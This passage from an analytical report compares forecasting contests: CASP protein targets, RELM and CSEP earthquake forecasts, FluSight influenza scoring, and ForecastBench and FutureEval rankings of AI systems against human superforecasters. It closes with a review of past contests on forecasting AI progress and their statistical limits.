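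A smaller problem is that even a hundred targets leave few of each type when an analyst divides them up. CASP16 had eight complexes of antibodies or similar molecules with the molecules they bind, a type that matters for medicine. One group did impressively on these, yet scores were poor on three of the eight, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell which part of the group's method explained its success. CASP17 made such complexes a separate category. Mao and Yang (2026), in *Chinese Research Team Wins Several Firsts in International Protein Structure Contest*, a report for the news agency Xinhua, list first places there and in several other categories for a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. Their information came from the supercomputer centre, which has an obvious interest in the result. Even if the report is accurate, a first place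 shows only that the team beat its rivals, and the problem may remain unsolved.

### Earthquakes in California

Seismologists cannot say when the next large earthquake will strike, so they forecast how many earthquakes of a given size to expect in an area over a given period. The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) working group set up a contest for such forecasts that ran from 2006 through 2010. It divided California and its surroundings into cells of 0.1 degrees of latitude and longitude, and divided magnitudes into steps of 0.1 starting at 4.95. Forecasters gave an expected number of earthquakes for each magnitude step in each cell. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) notes that testing the forecasts only on later earthquakes effectively removes the worry about overfitting, in which a model matches past data but has no real predictive power.

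*First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment* (Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) describes the experiment's strict rules and its results at the halfway point. The group agreed beforehand on the region, the earthquake catalogue, the statistical tests and the threshold for failing them. The forecasts were tables of numbers that stayed fixed for five years. When one team found errors in its forecasts and sent corrections in November 2006, the organisers kept the faulty versions in the original contest. They added a second comparison that included the corrected versions and tested all the forecasts only against earthquakes that occurred after the corrections arrived.

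The number test, or N-test, checks whether the total count of earthquakes is plausible if the forecast is right. In an example from Schorlemmer and colleagues, the forecast is 28.4 earthquakes and 30 occur. The test uses the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events, which gives a 66% chance of 30 or fewer. The forecast passes because that figure is between 2.5% and 97.5%.

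The likelihood test, or L-test, also considers where the earthquakes happened and how large they were. The organisers add up the forecast's log scores for the observed count in each combination of cell and magnitude. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) shows how this method relates to the scoring functions of decision theory. To check whether the total is unusually low, the organisers simulate many earthquake records, assuming the forecast is exactly right. If at least 95% of the simulated records have a higher total than the real one, the forecast fails.

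Results halfway through the experiment showed that the L-test can give a high score to a forecast that expects far too many earthquakes. One forecast, based on measurements of ground deformation, expected about 12 independent earthquakes in the area it covered during the first two and a half years. So few occurred that its N-test figure rounded to zero, yet its L-test result was 1.000, the highest possible. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) explains that every additional earthquake tends to lower the total score. A forecast that expects too many earthquakes therefore also expects a low total score, and the actual score in a quiet period is easily higher. The remedy is to compare the real record only with simulated ones that contain the same number of earthquakes.

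Another difficulty was the shortage of earthquakes. Only 12 reached the threshold in the first half of the experiment, and nine of those counted as mainshocks, the independent earthquakes left after aftershocks are set aside. The largest had a magnitude of 5.45, so the half-time results included none of the earthquakes that people fear most. Five of the 12 original mainshock forecasts failed the N-test because they predicted too many earthquakes. Three of those five passed when the comparison started ten months later, in November 2006.

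The Poisson assumption made matters worse because earthquakes cluster, so their numbers vary far more than the test allowed for. From 1932 to 2004, the Californian region averaged 15.45 such earthquakes per two and a half years, with a standard deviation of 9.99. A Poisson process with that average would have a standard deviation of about 3.9. The failures were legitimate in one sense, because the forecasters had agreed to state their uncertainty in Poisson terms, but they are poor evidence that a forecaster had the long-run rate wrong.

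By the end, the total had risen to 31 earthquakes. More than half of them were the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of April 2010 or events that could be associated with it. Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*, nevertheless found that a forecast by Helmstetter and colleagues was clearly the best, with or without aftershocks. Helmstetter and colleagues had made it by smoothing a map of past earthquakes that included many small ones.

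A small number of earthquakes could pick out a winner because each one lands in a single cell out of thousands. A forecast that gave that cell ten times its rival's rate gains 2.3 points of log score from one earthquake, minus whatever it loses by expecting too many elsewhere. By comparison, a yes-or-no question on which two forecasters say 60% and 70% separates them by about 0.15 points if the answer is yes. RELM could therefore distinguish forecasts by where they expected earthquakes, but was weak at distinguishing them by how many they expected. Consistency across earthquakes also mattered. Halfway through, another forecast had given the highest rate to four of the nine mainshocks, against three for Helmstetter's, but the head-to-head test still rejected it in Helmstetter's favour, presumably because it did badly on some of the rest.

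RELM's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), got more outcomes by lowering the threshold in its main Californian experiment to magnitude 3.95 and asking for a new forecast every day. It also froze the forecasters' computer code instead of their forecasts. The programs ran on CSEP's servers, took in each day's earthquakes and issued the next day's forecast with no human intervention. Between August 2007 and August 2018, 27 models produced 51,625 forecasts. In that time 597 earthquakes occurred, or about 54 a year, compared with six a year in RELM.

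Even with the larger sample, the results depended on the statistical distribution assumed. Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, ran the N-test on 21 of the models. Only two passed under a Poisson distribution, while 20 passed under a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more variation in the number of earthquakes. The negative binomial fits clustered earthquakes better, but it also makes the test easier to pass, so passing is only limited evidence that a forecast is accurate. Percentage error is easier to interpret. Nine of the 21 models came within 20% of the true total, including STEPJAVA, which forecast about 254 earthquakes over eight years, when 246 occurred.

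The models forecast location well (15 of the 21 passed) but did badly on sudden jumps in the number of earthquakes. Every available model underestimated the count on the day of the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake and on the first day of three other major sequences. Within two weeks of the start of those three sequences, over 80% of the models again matched the daily numbers. The models are therefore good mainly at forecasting the background rate and the aftermath. An average over eleven years can hide their failure at the start of a major sequence, which matters to people preparing for a large earthquake.

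Bayona and colleagues' reference is a fixed map of smoothed past seismicity, the same approach that won RELM. The map ignores recent events, so the comparison measures what a model gains by updating every day. CSEP has also published the forecasts, and *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* describes their format. Anyone can now compare a new model with the old ones on the same earthquakes, but the new model's test isn't blind because those earthquakes are already known.

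### FluSight and the weekly counts

In the early 2010s many researchers in the United States were forecasting influenza, but they predicted different quantities, measured accuracy in different ways, and mostly published their results months or years later. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, which reports a talk by Rebecca Borchering of the CDC, the agency started its influenza forecasting challenge in the 2013–14 season partly to make forecasts comparable and available in time to use. It has run the challenge every season since except 2020–21, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the usual pattern of respiratory illness.

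The early seasons used data from ILINet, a network of clinics that reports what share of patient visits are for influenza-like illness. Reports arrive late, so the figure for a given week can change after its first publication. Forecasters and organisers could therefore disagree in good faith about the outcome. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* records that the organisers decided in advance to score everything for that season against the data published for week 28 of 2016, which ended on 16 July. This avoided such disagreements and prevented anyone from choosing among revisions after seeing the forecasts.

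The scoring rule was less carefully designed. Teams spread their probability over bins, such as the possible weeks in which the season might peak. The organisers added the probability in the correct bin to that in the bins on either side, and took the logarithm of the sum. If the peak came in week 10, a team got full credit for probability on weeks 9, 10 and 11. Giving credit for near misses seems reasonable, but it makes the rule improper, because a forecaster can sometimes improve her expected score by hiding her uncertainty. Suppose she thinks weeks 9, 10 and 11 are equally likely. If she reports this, she gets the logarithm of two-thirds when the peak comes in week 9 or week 11, and her expected score is about −0.27. If she claims to be certain of week 10, she gets a perfect score of 0 in all three cases.

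For comparison, the organisers scored both a forecast based on the historical average and a simple ensemble that averaged all the teams' probabilities. A group of forecasters, the FluSight Network, then tried to improve on the simple ensemble by combining 21 forecasting systems and giving more weight to those with better past results. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S* describes how the network tested this method on seven past seasons and then on one season in real time. Based on the real-time results, the CDC adopted the weighted ensemble as its main approach for 2018–19.

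After the pandemic, the challenge switched to predicting weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza, and by 2021–22 teams were doing this nationally and for individual states and territories. They submitted quantiles, such as the number they thought admissions had a 75% chance of staying below. Their forecasts were now scored with the weighted interval score, which penalises wide ranges and adds a penalty when a range misses the outcome, in proportion to the size of the miss. The score approximates the CRPS and is proper, so teams have no incentive to feign certainty. But because it is measured in patients, averaging it across places and weeks gives the most weight to populous states and busy weeks.

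*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* shows that teams found it hard to beat a simple baseline. Only six of 23 models did so in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The ensemble came second in the first season and fifth in the next. That is a good record, since a health official would have had to guess in advance which individual models would beat it. The ensemble did less well at longer horizons. Like the individual models, it also had trouble when the epidemic changed rapidly, which is when hospitals would most like a warning.

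In FluSight, a team can have some 6,000 forecasts scored in a season, covering about 50 jurisdictions, four horizons and 30 weeks. These amount to far fewer than 6,000 independent tests, because neighbouring states share an epidemic, each week's count resembles the last, and the same count is the target of several forecasts made at different times. The share of models that beat the baseline rose from about a quarter to two-thirds in one year, which may reflect differences between the two seasons as much as any improvement in the models. The effective sample for judging whether a model can handle an unusual season is closer to the number of seasons.

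Later work on ensembles also had to deal with revised data. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* covers 2022 to 2025, when 26 to 30 teams took part each season. It set each model's weight using only the data available when the forecast was submitted. Weights based on the final figures would have let the ensemble benefit from corrections that no forecaster could have seen.

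### Natural outcomes and AI outcomes

The three contests only partly support the idea that natural outcomes are repeated, independent and objective in a way that AI milestones are not.

Large earthquakes are rare. El Mayor–Cucapah was the largest to hit California since 1992. Seismologists therefore score forecasts of smaller earthquakes, and they have good reason to think these are informative about large ones. The Gutenberg–Richter relation, an empirical law built into many of the models, describes how the frequency of earthquakes falls as magnitude rises. Forecasters of AI also score small events because large ones are rare, but they have no equally well-established relation between a benchmark score and, say, the automation of research.

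Natural outcomes are not independent either, as aftershocks and epidemics show, and some depend on human definitions. RELM's organisers used an algorithm to decide which earthquakes were mainshocks. With its standard settings, it classified an earthquake on 9 February 2008 as a mainshock and one two days later as a dependent event. When Schorlemmer and colleagues varied the settings over a plausible range, the algorithm treated the first earthquake as independent in only 4% of runs and the second in 96%. Whether a mainshock forecast got credit for either earthquake therefore depended on the algorithm's settings.

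The remaining difference is who can affect the outcome. An earthquake forecast does not affect the fault, and a protein folds the same way whether or not it appears in CASP. AI laboratories can read the forecasts, and they decide which models to build, which benchmarks to tune them for and which results to release. Influenza is in between, since a forecast could in principle lead to vaccinations that change the count, though the effect is probably small over one to four weeks.

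A more basic difference is that CASP scores computed structures, while a contest on AI progress scores forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Nobody in CASP was scored for predicting in 2018 that a program would reach a median score above 90 in 2020. That would have been a forecast of an AI capability milestone, and the CASP14 results would have resolved it. CASP is therefore a good model for measuring an AI capability fairly, but it offers little evidence that people can forecast when the capability will arrive. RELM and FluSight are better precedents for forecasting, and in both of them simple reference forecasts were hard to beat.

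| | CASP | RELM | FluSight since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of outcomes | Experimental laboratories | A public earthquake catalogue | Hospital reports |
| When entries freeze | 72 hours or about two weeks after release (2026) | Before the five years began | Every week in season |
| Who or what decides | Independent assessors | Automated tests agreed in advance | A fixed scoring formula |
| Reference | Public programs such as AlphaFold 3 | The rival forecasts | A simple baseline model |
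| Outcomes per round | 101 targets in 2024 | 31 earthquakes | Thousands of related weekly counts |

Five features of the designs account for most of what the contests were able to show, and organisers of AI contests could copy some of them much more easily than others:

- Many outcomes, or a few very detailed ones. CASP has collected about 1,300 targets over 16 rounds. RELM had 31 earthquakes but got a lot out of each because forecasters had committed themselves cell by cell. An AI contest short of milestones could likewise ask for a full probability distribution over dates or scores instead of a yes or a no.
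- Outcomes from people who are not contestants. Crystallographers gain nothing if a particular program wins. In AI, the laboratory that builds a model often runs the benchmark too, so an organiser would have to pay for independent runs or depend on figures from an interested party.
- Frozen forecasts or frozen code. This costs almost nothing to copy. RELM's treatment of the late correction is a useful precedent for AI contests, because a forecaster who wants to revise after a major announcement can join a new comparison that starts on that date.
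- A fixed reference that enters every round. AlphaFold 3 exposed the weakness of the human-led entries on drug-like molecules, and the baseline did the same for most influenza models in 2021–22. For AI benchmarks, the continuation of a trend could play this part if the organisers wrote down the formula before the contest opened.
- Repeated rounds under rules that overlap. FluSight's ensemble earned its place over several seasons, and CASP's practice of scoring by old and new criteria together lets readers follow a series through a change of measure. AI benchmarks may not last long enough for this. CASP took 26 years to reach the point where most single proteins were too easy, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified went from 55.0% to 80.9% within about a year.

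## Standing contests that rank human and AI forecasters

FRI's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval rank AI systems against skilled humans year-round on questions about ordinary news, such as elections, share prices and armed conflicts. Neither contest specialises in AI progress, but their questions produce hundreds of outcomes within months, which AI milestones cannot, so they can measure forecasting skill much more precisely. If that skill carried over to questions about AI, the rankings would show whose AI forecasts deserve attention.

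### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes half its questions from forecasting sites and generates the other half from public data. Software collects the "market" questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, giving priority to heavily traded ones. It writes the "dataset" questions by filling in templates with data from five public sources. In one template, the question is whether the number of protests in a country, such as Niger, will rise by at least 10% by a given date.

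Every two weeks, FRI draws a new set of questions from this pool. Entrants give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. AI teams get the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which is too little time to answer hundreds of them by hand.

The main safeguard is to ask about events that have not happened yet, such as next month's protest figures, because no training data can contain them. A language model tested on past events may simply remember them. Earlier benchmarks used events from after a model's supposed training cutoff, but Karger and colleagues note that these dates are estimates and that later stages of training can add newer information.

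Humans have taken part in the superforecaster comparison only once. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered questions from a set of 200, and their median forecast was clearly more accurate than the best language model (p < 0.001). AI systems have been answering new questions ever since, so FRI compares them by the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Market questions take their difficulty from the error of the market price. Dataset questions have no price, so, as Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains, FRI fits a statistical model to everyone's answers:

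Squared error = forecaster's effect + question's effect + noise

The model estimates all the effects together. A system that entered in 2026 has no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the comparison depends on other systems whose questions overlap with both. FRI acknowledges that this extrapolation gets less reliable with time.

### How FutureEval works

FutureEval avoids this problem by having humans and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes three parts: a leaderboard of AI models that all receive the same prompt, tournaments for bots that outside developers build, and a human baseline. The baseline comes partly from "Pros", forecasters Metaculus picks for their track record.

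In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten Pros forecast on 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. It then formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. Choosing the team by scores on the 99 shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions.

Metaculus combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compares the teams with a head-to-head score, which works like a peer score with two entrants. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means a team gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the other team did, and a one-point lead means about 1% more.

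### Results up to the end of 2026

The Pros have led in every comparison so far, but their lead has almost disappeared. Metaculus published intervals for the first five comparisons. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest score with a p-value of 0.935, and the interval beside that score is an approximation calculated from the p-value.

| Round | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
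|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The narrowing after Q2 2025 is hard to attribute to chance, because the intervals for that round and for spring 2026 are far apart. Differences in the questions could still explain part of it. The two rounds had similar numbers of shared questions, but the spring interval is less than half as wide, which means that the gap between the two teams' scores varied much less from question to question. That would happen if the bots had caught up, but also if the questions had left less room for disagreement.

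The summer result does not establish that the two teams are equally good. A p-value of 0.935 means that if they were, a gap of at least 0.26 points would appear in 93.5% of such rounds, not that they are 93.5% likely to be equal. The data are also consistent with a Pro lead of six points or a bot lead of nearly the same size. To show that the teams are practically equal, an analyst would have to choose a margin too small to matter and show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside it. With a margin of one point and the spread of scores seen in spring, this would take about 1,300 questions even if the measured gap were exactly zero. Metaculus warned readers not to mistake its spring result for a tie.

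Other figures from the same rounds still favour the humans slightly. In spring, the Pro team did better on 64% of the questions, but the bot team often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every individual bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

ForecastBench reached a similar point in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. FRI tested whether each system could be as accurate as the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence of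 a difference, but that doesn't make it evidence that the system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. FRI said that overlapping intervals made the results more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for any AI system. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated both results from FRI's data. Cassi's Brier score beat the market price by 0.0220 on average (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters' beat it by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). The order of the two is close to meaningless because the superforecasters' figure rests on only 57 resolved questions. With a typical spread of 0.10 per question, reliably detecting a difference of about 0.005 would take more than 3,000 shared questions.

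### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. His bot beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

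This was a big change from earlier Cups. Metaculus's own bots had finished 37th in summer 2025, 23rd that autumn and 33rd in spring 2026. Each time they placed in the top 6% of all entrants, but below the median among people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Preseen, one of the startups, had already come third in spring 2026.

The win is weaker evidence about the best human forecasters than the Pro comparison is. Anyone can enter the Cup, and many strong forecasters may not enter for a share of $5,000. The scoring also rewards staying close to the truth for longer, which favors software that can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares these tournaments to exhibition matches, even though its author works with Preseen and so had reason to present them as more important.

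### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July claim and repeats its objection to the human baseline from 2024. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone, under time pressure, with little chance to update. Good Judgment has its superforecasters work in teams and revise their forecasts, and it cites randomised trials in which teams outperformed individuals. FRI had already listed the old human data as a caveat and announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that a round in the same format would repeat the flaw. Good Judgment is right that "superforecaster parity" here means parity with individuals' pooled answers. ForecastBench has not tested whether teams would still be ahead of the best AI systems.

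A more technical objection is that an AI system could submit the market price as its own forecast, because ForecastBench shows entrants the price of each market question as it stood ten days before the deadline. FRI itself had reported that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Good Judgment points out that the forecast and the price were identical on 26 of 122 questions.

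FRI's scoring deals with part of this problem, because it measures entrants on market questions by how much they improve on the market. Dominus calculated that copying every price would score 70.93 on the Brier Index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Copying the more recent price on the day of the deadline would have scored 72.26, so copying alone can't explain Cassi's result, though it may explain much of the performance of lower-ranked entrants. FRI's own baseline models scored about 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it.

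The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some wrote in their reasoning that they had used them. Few entrants, human or AI, seem to have improved much on the prices. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better after he corrected for testing so many. Cassi and the superforecasters were significantly better only without that correction. Dominus defends leaving it out for those two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable, although those people chose them partly for their scores on the same leaderboard.

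He also found that comparing the published index across dates can be misleading. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. The score fell because the index includes the average difficulty of the question pool, which had risen.

Good Judgment also objects that ForecastBench accepts only yes-or-no questions, while most of Good Judgment's clients need probabilities for several outcomes or for a range of numbers. FRI plans to add questions in autumn 2026 that forecasters answer with quantiles, as they do in FluSight. FutureEval already has numerical and multiple-choice questions. In spring, the bot team led by 3.47 points on the numerical questions and trailed by 5.02 on the multiple-choice ones, but with only 21 and 9 questions respectively, neither figure means much.

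FRI values market questions because they often require judgement about unusual events, where a long data series helps less. Good Judgment replies that some are "dataset questions in market clothing", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This seems fair for those examples, though nobody has published a count of such questions.

FutureEval can't settle the dispute about superforecasters because its Pros are a different group. Good Judgment says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that people must forecast on at least 100 questions on its public site before it will consider them for superforecaster status. The company has invited the leading AI laboratories to a contest under conditions it considers proper, and said that none had replied.

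### Whether the skill carries over to AI milestones

None of these results shows who is good at forecasting AI. Metaculus lists artificial intelligence as one of 17 categories in its spring round but gives neither the number of AI questions nor any scores by topic. One of its sample questions was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March 2026, which concerns an AI company rather than AI capabilities. ForecastBench classifies its questions by subject to keep each set varied, but its leaderboard separates scores only by question type and whether the question has resolved. Its dataset questions come from sources such as conflict records, economic statistics and share prices, so any questions on AI capabilities are probably among its market questions.

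Separate scores for AI questions might not help much anyway. If the 99 questions that both the Pros and the bots answered had been spread evenly over the 17 categories, about six would have been about AI. With the spread of scores seen in spring, the 95% interval for six questions would be almost 20 points either side of the average, which is as large as the Pros' biggest lead in any round.

The contests also provide little evidence about forecasts years ahead. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved by May. ForecastBench collects dataset forecasts at fixed horizons, which jump from one year to three, so the superforecasters' three-year forecasts from July 2024 will not resolve until July 2027. The parity claim therefore includes no dataset forecast of more than a year. Neither contest's published results compare humans with AI systems by time to resolution. In a 2015 study by Barbara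 Mellers and others, mentioned in Hindustan Times, superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. That suggests human skill extends some way into the future, but the study was about general events.

An AI system's skill at general forecasting may not carry over to forecasting AI milestones. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice about most news, but it would have led to large errors in forecasting a score that climbed as fast as the one on SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster with much less general skill who knew to extrapolate the trend could have done better.

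AI milestones also depend heavily on each other, so forecasting them well requires conditional reasoning, such as judging how a new model's result on one benchmark should change the forecast for another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post drawing on conversations with people at FRI, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested this about a year earlier. The people at FRI thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were working on an experiment to measure the gap.

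Some skills probably transfer, since reading resolution criteria closely, keeping up with the news and avoiding overconfidence should help on almost any question. A strong record in these contests is therefore a reason to take someone's AI forecasts more seriously, but it can't replace a record on AI questions.

Matching superforecasters is itself an AI milestone that people had tried to predict. Kučinskas and colleagues' later estimate was May 2027, with a 95% interval of April 2026 to May 2028. FRI announced the milestone in July 2026, near the early end of that range. In a survey that FRI published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. These forecasts remain open, since matching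 the baseline isn't the same as beating it, but the later dates look slow. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI models would overtake its Pros by mid-2027, which is also still possible.

Many of the people surveyed thought an early AI win would mean little. Some pointed to the number of data-heavy questions. One respondent noted that with new AI systems tested every two weeks, a system would eventually pass the mark by chance. The forecast would then come true without the capability people had in mind. The same problem would apply to any milestone that counts the best of many attempts.

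Having AI systems forecast AI progress also creates a conflict of interest, because their developers can affect the outcomes. For instance, xAI and Google DeepMind both enter ForecastBench and release models whose scores could affect the answer to a question about AI benchmarks. Employees of AI laboratories who enter forecasting contests have the same conflict, but organisers can at least ask a person to declare it.

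An AI forecaster's record may also go out of date before its forecasts resolve. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks humans still have an edge on questions that run for years, although competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. Because developers keep replacing these systems, one that makes a three-year forecast about AI will probably be obsolete by the time the forecast comes due, and its score will be a poor guide to the system people are then using.

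## Open contests on AI progress

Only a few contests have invited the public to forecast AI progress. Before 2025, forecasters in these contests tended to underestimate how fast benchmark scores would rise. Entrants in AI Digest's survey for 2025, the best documented of the contests, came much closer. They may have been better forecasters, but the people and questions were also different, and OpenAI announced a major advance while the survey was open.

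### The contests before 2025

Metaculus and the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects data on the field, ran one of the first contests in 2018 and 2019. It reportedly had 100 questions and an interim Brier score of 0.146. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, which is much worse, but if 18% of the events happened, forecasting 18% for every event would score about 0.146 too. Measuring the outcomes was already a concern. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises an October 2019 AI Index workshop, where one concern was that researchers abandon easy test sets for harder ones, which makes long-term progress difficult to follow.

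In 2023 Metaculus disputed a critic's claim that its community's AI forecasts were near chance. The critic had calculated a Brier score of 0.237 for them. Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset of its questions, and reviewed every AI question that had resolved. The review covered 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users, and 88 numerical questions, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users. On the yes-or-no questions, the community's median scored 0.207. A second aggregate, which gives more weight to users with better records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%, scored 0.182.

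Metaculus reasonably defended its community's Brier score of 0.207 by noting that even perfectly calibrated forecasters score poorly on questions with probabilities near 50%. In a simulation where the community was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. But always forecasting 50% is easy to beat, and if 30% of the 64 events happened, forecasting 30% every time would have scored about as well as the community did.

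The community did better on the numerical questions. With each question's range rescaled from 0 to 1, its average CRPS was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the range. That is a skill score of 44%, against 17% on the yes-or-no questions. The even spread is a weak reference here too, because hardly anyone who knows a benchmark's current score would consider every possible future score equally likely. The second aggregate scored slightly worse than the median, at 0.103. One of the review's authors explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and pushing its forecasts further made this worse. The review also included questions about funding, AI laws and export bans, so it only partly measures forecasting of AI capabilities.

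A tournament with prize money provides better evidence on the direction of the errors. The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned it from Metaculus in 2019, with 111 questions and horizons from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. For each question, he found the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the outcome fell. These percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100 if forecasters are calibrated, and bunch at the high end if they underestimate progress.

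Prieto found no evidence of bias over all 69 questions combined, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. Some of these overestimates may have little to do with AI. One set of questions used the TOP500, a list of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. Another counted new papers over periods of about six months, and conference timing can affect such counts.

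The prize money did not obviously improve accuracy. The average log score when questions closed was 0.701, on a scale where spreading probability evenly scores zero, and about 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. Leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier series of AI questions in 2019 and 2020, and averaged 1.766 on its 11 numerical questions. Prieto suggests that the tournament's questions were harder or that people put less effort into them. Accuracy did not depend on the time between a question's closing and its resolution, or on the number of people who answered it, which ranged from 25 to 100.

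In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest from Hypermind, a forecasting company. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, for each June from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022, they expected about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. The actual scores were about 50% and 67%, and forecasters had given very little probability to scores that high. Progress on a third benchmark, which tested image classifiers against deliberately misleading inputs, was slower than they expected.

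Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for 2023 and graded a second year of results. Anyone forecasting after mid-2022 already knew about the jump on MATH, so a good result in the second year would show that they could learn from a surprise, but not that they could anticipate one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY.

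### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest opened its survey on 30 November 2024 and closed it on 20 January 2025, so respondents were forecasting 11 to 13 months ahead. The survey had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Five of the 11 questions were about benchmarks, four about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models, one about revenue and one about public opinion.

AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, and its respondents were unusual. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while the median date for a similar milestone in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents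 saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
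| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined annualized revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Public concern about technology | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has about 360 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. On RE-Bench, the code a system starts with scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue times twelve, summed across OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Public concern is the share of Americans in Gallup polls who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

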